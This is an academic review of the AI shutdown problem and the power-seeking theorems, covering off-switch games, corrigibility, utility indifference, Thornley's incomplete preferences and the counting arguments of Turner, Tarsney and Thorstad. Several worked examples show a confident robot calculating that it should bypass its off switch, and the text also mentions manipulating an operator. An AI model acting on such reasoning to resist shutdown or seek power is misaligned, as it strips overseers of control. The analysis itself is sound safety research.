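Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without a human check. It can propose the plan and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know whether the plan is good for her. Switching off is worth 0.

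Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and she never makes mistakes, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot should therefore wait, and would give up as much as 4 in expected value to keep the switch working.

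The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never hurts, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good and loses nothing by waiting.

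Now suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, and the person makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.5. Waiting is worth less because there is a 19 per cent chance that the plan is good and the person blocks it, but only a 4 per cent chance that it is bad and she blocks it. The robot should therefore bypass the switch, even though its only aim is to help her.

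If the robot were less sure, it would do better to wait for the same person. At a probability of 0.6, waiting for a person who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth 4, compared with 2 for acting. In general, if p is the probability that the plan is good and e is the person's error rate, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is therefore better when e is less than 1 − p, which means the robot should defer when the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan. A robot that is 95 per cent sure should defer only to a person who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, the limit is one mistake in a thousand, and few human overseers are that reliable.

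This rule holds only when the possible gain and loss are equal. If a bad plan would lose 100 instead of 10, then even at 95 per cent confidence, acting is worth 4.5 and waiting for the same fallible person is worth 6.6. So a confident robot can still have good reason to defer on decisions that might go very badly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

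Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's approval rises with the plan's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her choices don't depend on the plan's value, the first term is zero and the robot can't gain by waiting. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has information about what it is supposed to do that the toddler lacks, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

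In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was steeper when it had more plans to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. But too little uncertainty is dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot estimate a person's preferences from what she communicates. When the person sometimes chooses badly, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. A learning method that gives a single best estimate of what people want, with no margin of error, therefore risks producing a robot that disables its switch.

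The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. A robot that keeps learning about people would also tend to become more confident and less tolerant of their mistakes, so its incentive to defer could fade as it became more capable.

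The result also depends on the robot trying to do what the person wants. Otherwise, being uncertain about what she wants gives it no reason to defer to her. If the robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, for example, her decision to switch it off gives it no information about whether the coffee would have arrived.

### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

Bostrom's argument for goal preservation resembles the one for survival. An agent's later decisions will serve its present goals better if it still has those goals. The argument covers only final goals. The chess robot should readily drop an instrumental goal, such as mastering a particular opening, once it learns that the opening loses.

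Bostrom allows for exceptions besides the agent that adopts promise-keeping to win partners. An agent with a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming compassionate, would have a reason to change them. An agent might also delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than its likely importance justified.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) makes a deeper objection, arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without ever violating means-rationality. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. The paper distinguishes this from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's goals for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies on means-rationality because it is supposed to apply whatever an agent's goals are.

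In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and doesn't paint. She has therefore worked towards the goal on every day that she had it.

Southan and colleagues consider what they call the delay objection, which says that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the means it will lack is the goal itself. By the time the wall is left unfinished, Marian no longer wants a blue wall, so she hasn't failed at any goal she has.

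In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic answered that an agent is means-irrational when it neglects a necessary step, whether or not it later counts as having failed. Marian must keep her goal to finish the blue wall, and she neglects that step while she still wants the wall. This seems right. The exception also has the odd consequence that Marian would be irrational if she poured away tomorrow's paint and kept her goal, but apparently not if she let the goal lapse as well. She can see in advance that the wall will stay unfinished either way.

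Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent values the future. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips today. It can keep its goal and make ten more tomorrow, or change its goal tonight and make ten cakes tomorrow instead. If it judges both days by the goal it has now, keeping the goal scores 20 and changing it scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it has on that day, both choices score 20, and it could score higher by switching to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. If it considers only today, both choices score 10. Only the first way of valuing the future gives the machine a reason to protect its present goal.

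The agents in Omohundro's argument are built that way, because each maximises a single utility function over everything that will happen, so the timing problem barely weakens his argument about them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds a bias towards preserving desires, even when an agent's desires are random. But rationality alone doesn't give a system reason to keep its goals, since the machine that looks only at today can be perfectly good at choosing means to its ends and still not care what it will want tomorrow.

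Another commenter argued that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for a very useful AI that doesn't. Southan found this plausible but replied that it is a different argument, because it depends on what developers are likely to build, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to cover even a superintelligence unlike anything we know. He also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claimed only that an agent that gives up its goal isn't being irrational.

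### Making an agent indifferent

If an agent's incentive to persist depends on how its preferences are structured, designers might be able to remove it by structuring them differently. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the AI could try to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

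*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a full solution would need. The agent should shut down safely when someone presses a button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the button press. It should also pass these properties on to any subsystems it creates and keep them when it modifies itself. The paper analyses several utility functions designed to achieve this and finds none that meets all the requirements.

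The basic method is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Let U_X be the utility function for normal work and U_Y the one for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_X. If somebody does, it receives U_Y plus a payment:

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

Suppose the best the agent can expect from normal work is 100, and the best it can expect from shutting down cleanly is 10. It gets an extra reward of 90 if the button is pressed, so it expects 100 either way. It won't use any resources to block the button or to get someone to press it.

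But the agent has no reason to keep the button working either. It has no reason to repair a broken wire, and it has a reason to remove the button if doing so would save even a few resources. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement. Another problem is that U_Y has a minus sign in θ, and subtracting a utility function can reward an agent for making things worse by that function's standard. According to the same entry, an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein has led people to regard this version as flawed.

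### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied why the problem is so hard. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause this, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains one of his results, published in 2024. In that result, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Each choice leads to a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

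Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. For example, its preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, and they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). It plans by working backwards from the last decision to the first. And it cares about interference with the shutdown button only insofar as this changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Given all six assumptions, the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it thinks it will do better by staying on, and will cause it to be pressed if it thinks it will do better by being off.

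Thornley also shows that agents meeting fairly mild conditions will often do this even when they must give up something they value, and that more patient agents will give up more. This is awkward for developers, because a system needs a kind of patience to carry out long projects.

If an agent values being on and being off equally, a small change in either option can end that indifference. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down now and running for another week to make 10 widgets, and it prefers more widgets to fewer. If it can rank any two outcomes, it must then prefer running for the week and making 11 widgets to shutting down now, so it has a reason to block its shutdown button. If it would make only 9 widgets, it has a reason to press the button itself.

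Thornley's proposed solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the law career paid an extra £100 a year. This is different from valuing the two careers equally, because then the extra £100 would settle the choice. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a week with 11 widgets to a week with 10, but would have no preference between running for a week and shutting down now.

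He proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind would choose as if the probabilities of runs of different lengths didn't matter. Suppose leaving the button alone gives an even chance of a short run with 4 widgets or a long run with 10. Blocking the button raises the chance of a long run to 90 per cent, but means making one fewer widget in either case. An ordinary maximiser compares the averages, which are 7 for leaving the button alone and 8.4 for blocking it, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length. Leaving the button alone gives 4 widgets instead of 3 in a short run and 10 instead of 9 in a long one, so the agent leaves it alone.

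The proof shows what an agent with these preferences would do, but not whether training can reliably produce one. Designers would also have to specify which endings count as a shutdown. If every breakdown counted, the agent would use no resources to avoid breaking down. It is also unclear whether the preferences would last in a system that can rewrite itself. If Omohundro is right about self-improvement, such a system would remove them, because incomplete preferences depart from the standard model of rational choice. *The Veto Variable* assumes complete preferences, so its argument doesn't apply to Thornley's agents.

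According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, some of the natural responses to Thornley reject a different assumption, that the agent must be indifferent to tampering. An agent might object to interfering with its own shutdown button the way an honest person objects to lying, even when the result would be better. Its designers would then have to define interference well enough to cover methods they hadn't thought of, such as persuading the operator to take a long holiday.

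*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It extends the off-switch game by attaching to each option a shutdown instruction, which the robot can block or bring about, and it requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not affect each other. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can matter so much more than another that no amount of the second makes up for a loss of the first. If obeying the switch came first, no amount of useful work could justify disabling it. But an agent that maximised obedience would also give up any amount of useful work to make the switch even slightly more reliable.

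### Leaving the system's own existence out of its reasoning

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that designers should remove the interest in survival itself, instead of trying to restrain a system that has one. Mao's formal definition compares two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is operating. The agent is existentially indifferent if

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

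where U is its utility and G is how far it achieves its final goal. In other words, it places no value on running beyond what running contributes to the goal.

But the coffee robot already meets this definition. It doesn't value its own existence, and it avoids shutdown only because it can't deliver the coffee if it's switched off. Mao accepts that an indifferent system may correctly judge that its goal is better served if it keeps running, and may act on that judgement. Existential indifference would stop a system from valuing survival for its own sake, but the convergence argument doesn't depend on that motive.

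Mao therefore adds a constraint that stops the system from treating its own existence as variable when it plans how to achieve its goals. If the coffee robot couldn't consider being off, it couldn't plan to avoid it. But it might still reason that the coffee will arrive only if the machine in the corridor keeps its power supply, and protect that machine without identifying it as itself. A constraint strict enough to rule this out might also stop the robot from planning to recharge its battery.

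Mao acknowledges that the definition doesn't translate directly to today's trained networks, which have no explicit utility function. In the experiments, Mao scored 600 texts written by AI models for signs of accepting an ending, and found that further training on 500 synthetic examples moved a model's writing in the intended direction on all five measures. Mao didn't test whether the retrained model would let someone shut it down, although other researchers have run shutdown experiments on current models. Mao also says the training would be worthless if it produced a system that writes calmly about its own end but still acts to prevent it, a problem that samples of its writing couldn't reveal.

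## What do the theorems on power-seeking prove?

Whether an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown depends on its goal, and nobody can check every possible goal. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove theorems that hold for most goals. This requires exact definitions of "power" and "most", and much of the disagreement about the theorems is over those definitions.

### Taking resources from one region to use in another

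Benson-Tilsen and Soares published one of the earliest results in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model, which Thorstad restates and criticises in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent decides how many resources to put into each region and what to do there. At the next step, it can put the resources it gets back into any region. The agent maximises the sum of its utilities for all the regions over a fixed number of steps.

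The theorems are about "cheap lunches", which are ways of acting in a region that always return the resources invested and sometimes yield more. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region where a cheap lunch is available, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in that region.

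Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe of bits. The agent maximizes the number of 1s, weighted by region. It can destroy a 1 to get a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in any region. Suppose people live in a region of 100 ones with a weight of 0.9, and another region has 100 zeros and a weight of 1. If the agent leaves everything alone, the total value is 90. If it destroys every 1 in the human region and uses the energy in the other one, the total is 100. It therefore chooses the second option, although it values a 1 in the human region almost as much as a 1 in the other.

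This outcome depends on the weight given to the human region and on value rising linearly with the number of 1s. If the human region had a weight of 1.1, the agent would have no reason to strip it, because doing so would lower the total from 110 to 100. If value rose with the square root of the number of 1s in each region, the agent would move only about 55 of the 100 bits. Thorstad raises both objections, arguing that designers would presumably give people a high weight and that philosophers have long studied ways of valuing outcomes that resist sacrificing one group for another.

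Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even an agent that gave people a high weight would rearrange their region into whatever pattern it valued most, which is unlikely to suit complicated human preferences. That may be true, but the theorems don't prove it. They show what an agent with given values would do with resources it can easily take, but not how many possible agents have such values.

### Counting reward functions

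*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) directly addresses the question of "most" goals. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and gets a reward that depends on its state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy gets as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, with values near 1 describing a patient agent.

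They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer influence it. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit for patient agents. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have.

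Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then choose one of three other states to remain in forever. Let every state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best for one reward function in four. The POWER of being shut down is 1/2, the expected value of one such random number, while the POWER of still being on is 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three.

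A less patient agent is more willing to shut down. If it looks only one step ahead, it compares the reward for being shut down with the reward for being on but undecided, and shutdown is best for half of reward functions. For a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for a proportion 1/2 − γ/4 of them.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in 6 of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many rearrangements of any given reward function favour that action as favour the alternative.

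The count works because of a symmetry in the environment. If some states are relabelled, everything the agent can do after shutting down is also something it can do after staying on, and staying on gives it further options. Turner and colleagues prove that when one action's options contain a relabelled copy of another's, the action with more options tends to be optimal at any discount rate. Few environments meet the exact conditions for that result. Their more widely applicable result is that agents maximising average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in larger sets of final states or cycles. These agents therefore tend not to stay in any particular state for ever. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so the agents tend to avoid it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, most reward functions make it best for Pac-Man to avoid immediate death, even though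 few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Keeping options open can be harmless. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it permanently removes options. Gaining POWER also isn't always optimal. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one route keeps three end states within reach and another keeps only two of them. The first route has more POWER, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the first is usually a detour.

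POWER differs from empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent can influence what it later senses. Suppose two positions lead to the same number of final states, but only one lets the agent choose its route independently of its destination. Empowerment can be the same in both, because it depends only on what the agent can reach at the end. POWER is usually higher in the position where the agent can also choose its route, because some goals depend on what happens along the way.

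POWER also assumes that the agent will find the best policy. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since one available policy picks the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually adopt. Under this variant, an agent can have more power in a position with two end states it knows how to reach than in one with three, if it will never discover the actions that lead to two of those three. An agent can then gain power just by learning how its surroundings work.

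### When the rewards are not alike

The figure of one in four depends on treating shutdown like any other end state. It changes if the rewards are drawn differently:

| Rewards in the example | How often shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| All four independent, between 0 and 1 | 25% |
| A, B and C always share a single reward | 50% |
| Shutdown between 0 and 2, the others between 0 and 1 | 62.5% |
| Shutdown fixed at 0.9, the others between 0 and 1 | 73% |
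| Shutdown fixed at 0.5, the others between 0 and 1 | 12.5% |

None of these figures contradicts the theorem. When shutdown's reward can be as high as 2, the theorem compares this way of drawing rewards with three rearrangements, in which A, B or C has the wider range instead. In each of these, shutdown is best only 12.5 per cent of the time, so the average over all four arrangements is again 25 per cent. But if a developer has deliberately given shutdown the wider range, the other three arrangements do not affect what that developer's agent will do.

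Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats all rearrangements equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. Their measure of power, POWER, also depends on how likely each reward is assumed to be. For example, when shutdown's reward can be as high as 2, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and staying on has a POWER of 3/4, so an agent that seeks POWER will shut itself down.

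The theorems also assume an optimal agent, a finite number of states, and an environment the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. They add that nobody yet understands formally when a POWER-seeking agent would disempower others.

### Agents that do not maximise reward

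*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. It calls a decision procedure retargetable if changing the procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be a utility function or the rewards that developers use in training.

Suppose that whenever a procedure picks shutdown, n rearrangements of its settings would make it pick another end state instead, and that these rearrangements never produce the same settings twice. Then at least n times as many settings make it pick another end state as make it pick shutdown. In the example, n is 3, because shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of A, B or C. So at least three-quarters of the arrangements favour staying on.

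The argument relies on counting settings, so it applies to agents that make decisions in very different ways. An agent that always picks the worst end state will shut down for one reward function in four, because shutdown is as likely to have the lowest reward as the highest. An agent that ignores rewards and picks at random will shut down a quarter of the time. The result also applies to agents that pick at random from the end states that are good enough, although designers might hope that such modest aims would remove the tendency to avoid shutdown.

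Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem doesn't cover every agent that settles for a good-enough outcome, because it applies only to procedures that depend solely on the expected utilities of the options. Suppose an agent considers any reward above 0.5 good enough, and always chooses shutdown when shutdown qualifies. Its choice also depends on which option is shutdown, so the theorem doesn't apply. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, this agent shuts down at least half the time. When all four end states are good enough, rearranging their rewards never makes it stay on.

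Whether a retargetable agent tends to survive depends on whether its settings change which actions it prefers or which final outcomes it prefers. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down. An agent that picks its first action according to a reward attached to each action will usually choose one of the other four and die. An agent that chooses by final outcome will usually climb down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

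They argue that more capable learning methods will tend to be more retargetable. An older algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, whatever rewards it is given. An algorithm that can reach a sword a few rooms away will get it if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, and will stay if the key is worth more. A developer can redirect this algorithm by swapping the two rewards. The theorem requires this flexibility, which also makes the algorithm useful.

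Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes its fifth chapter as making that extension. But in the paper with Tadepalli, from the same year, he warns that a reward function only loosely describes a trained agent's goals. Training uses rewards to adjust a network, and the finished network need not try to obtain reward in unfamiliar situations. Applying the theorem to such a system therefore requires assuming that different training rewards would produce different internal goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that they would, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. If so, they say, advanced reinforcement learning would train power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

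*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) continued this line of work. Tarsney groups its theorem with others that assume an agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. Thorstad interprets the theorem as a result about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about pursuing power in general.

In the example with four end states, training can make an agent more likely to accept shutdown without ruling out refusal. Suppose that all 24 rankings of the end states are equally likely before training. If the agent learns to prefer A to B, 12 rankings remain, and shutdown is still first in a quarter of them. If the agent learns to prefer shutdown to both A and B, 8 rankings remain, with shutdown first in 6 and C first in 2. If those 8 are still equally likely, an agent that accepted shutdown every time in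 training would have a one in four chance of refusing it when C first became available. The chance would be lower if training also gave the agent a general willingness to shut down.

### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney looks for a more general result that doesn't depend on rewards collected over time or on a particular kind of environment. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery over those outcomes. The agent's power at any point depends on which lotteries it can still choose.

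A "random agent" maximises expected utility, expects its utilities to stay the same, and breaks ties at random. To express complete ignorance of what the agent wants, Tarsney puts three conditions on how its utilities are randomly chosen. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must give an equally likely utility function. Every range of utility functions must have some chance of occurring. The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, because such an agent would have no goals.

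Given a choice between two positions, a kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. The result has to hold for every way of generating utilities that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests four definitions of having more power:

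| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strictly convergent |
| Interiority | A set that extends beyond the other position's lotteries in every direction | Absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weakly convergent only |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strictly convergent |

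The more powerful position has an advantage when it includes every lottery available from the weaker one, because the extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off and might include the one it wants. Convergence isn't absolute because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries.

To illustrate interiority, suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while another lets the agent shift a tenth of the total probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes can do better in the second position. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may give an agent this kind of advantage, but he says this is a considerable idealisation because it assumes that resources help with every goal.

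Permuted inclusion covers the case where the two positions lead to different outcomes. In the shutdown example, the agent gets one certain outcome if it shuts down and can choose among three if it stays on. None of the three is the shutdown outcome, but relabelling A as shutdown makes the set of three include it. A random agent is more likely to stay on here, but permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee this in other cases, because the extra options may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the position with more options anyway.

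Tarsney shows this with an example that has three outcomes. If the agent goes up, it gets a lottery that gives the outcomes probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). If it goes down, it can choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more power, since swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first. The additional lottery only benefits agents that would go down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way.

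Survival counts as an increase in power by inclusion if an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get the same lottery it would have got by dying. It then has every option that death offers, and usually more. The same is true in the shutdown example if the agent can stay on now and still shut down later with the same result. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. It fails if staying on has effects of its own, such as using electricity, or if the agent wants to shut down before a deadline.

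Acquiring free information has a similar effect. As in Good's theorem, the agent can always ignore what it learns, so the information never removes a lottery the agent could already choose and may add new ones.

Gallow objects that if power means the ability to get what you want with no downside, it is trivially useful by definition. Tarsney grants that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but points out that they have consequences for choices where gaining power does have a downside. If one position is more powerful by interiority, every agent with goals will accept some small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. If it is more powerful by inclusion, some agents will and others won't. The more serious limitation is that real options can seldom be ranked in either way, because almost every choice closes off something that an alternative would have left open.

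### Choices that power does not settle

Tarsney proves that no score can rank any two positions by power and correctly predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof for four outcomes uses two positions. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

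Suppose the agent is easy to please, and gives three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the other 0. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives it 5/6. If the agent is instead hard to please, and gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, eliminating a bad outcome gives it 1/3 and boosting the good one gives it 1/2. Tarsney's conditions allow random agents to be almost always easy to please or almost always hard to please. So nobody can say which position a random agent would be more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals come from.

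Tarsney considers a natural measure of power, which is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. The two positions are exactly equal by this measure, yet a random agent could be almost certain to choose either one, depending on how its goals arose.

The problem largely disappears when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility, whether easy or hard to please, can't do better in any other position. Absolute power is unrealistic, but near-absolute power is almost as valuable to such an agent, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities. An agent with a good chance of getting near-absolute power may make large sacrifices or take large risks for it, unless its prospects are already good without it.

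The theorem is therefore more informative about a system that could dominate the world than about one that has to live among powerful rivals. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and pursuing it is dangerous and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about how agents would behave in such a world. Evidence from weak systems could also understate what the same systems would do if they could gain much greater power.

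As with control, more power for one agent need not mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would defer to any one of them who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer, power is at least partly the ability to stop one another. Tarsney leaves it to later work to establish when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

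### From power-seeking to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that none of this gives strong direct support to the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove that certain agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that very patient agents would also gather resources at others' expense. The proof would help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an agent that was trying to take over, but not why an agent would try to.

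He also asks why rearranged reward functions should matter. An agent acts on the goal it has, whatever most rearrangements of that goal would favour. The number of such rearrangements is relevant only if developers could easily have produced one of them by mistake. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to avoid those that encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this needs its own argument. A person who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values would count against helping, but that gives no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

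Thorstad's best objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can move among freely but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 12 states in the example above, it would contain the best end state for 12 of every 15 reward functions. By the same counting argument, developers could make an agent safe by adding enough harmless states to Dreamland.

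Defenders of the theorem could answer that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, which would bring the figure for Dreamland in the example back down to one in four. But the same agent might also value A, B and C alike, and then the figure would be one in two. The result depends on how finely we divide the world into states, which the theorem doesn't specify. If defenders instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy solution.

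It seems right that an agent that wanted to make paperclips wouldn't be tempted by Dreamland, since there are no paperclips there, and this is a good reason not to rely on Dreamland as a safety measure. But this argument, like the one about fetching coffee, depends on what the goal requires and doesn't involve counting reward functions. The objection may therefore weaken the theorem more than it weakens the informal argument that agents would avoid shutdown.

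Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or care why they shouldn't. This objection is weaker against Tarsney, whose theorems allow the agent any utilities over outcomes, including moral ones, and don't model its thinking as reinforcement learning. Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so the overall tendency to seek power could remain. But developers do know something about their systems and can try to train them to dislike seeking power.

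Tarsney presents his theorems as a partial answer to Thorstad, whose argument, in his view, mainly shows that earlier theorems fail to support a general claim about power-seeking, not that the claim is false. Tarsney adds that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random, and he accepts that these systems might be predictably disinclined to seek power. He thinks the most interesting figure is the probability that such an agent would seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would have serious consequences. Calculating that probability would require knowing which goals training tends to produce, which none of the theorems establishes.

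## Does usefulness for most goals predict what a real system will do?

A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but very few set out to make that much. Trying would take up most of their time, and they would probably fail. Gallow uses this example to show that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Whether an agent should pursue it also depends on the effort and resources required, the risks, and what else the agent could be doing.

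Like Thorstad, he therefore separates two claims. His convergent instrumental value thesis is that power and resources would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent. His instrumental convergence thesis is that it would probably be rational for such an agent to pursue them. Only the second predicts behaviour. People often blur the two by saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, which could mean either.

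Some people reply that acquiring resources and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. This is right about some drawbacks, since an agent that hates trading may hate it just as much when it trades very well. But time is different. If an agent wants to deliver milk soon and can earn money in a second instead of a month, stopping to earn some hardly delays the milk.

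### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by supposing that nobody knows anything about the agent's desires. He represents them as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, higher for outcomes the agent likes more, and he draws each number at random, independently of the others. Every number has the same expected value and is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it.

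The outcomes are detailed enough to include what the agent did to bring them about. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might therefore prefer not to interrupt its work to disempower humanity, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards.

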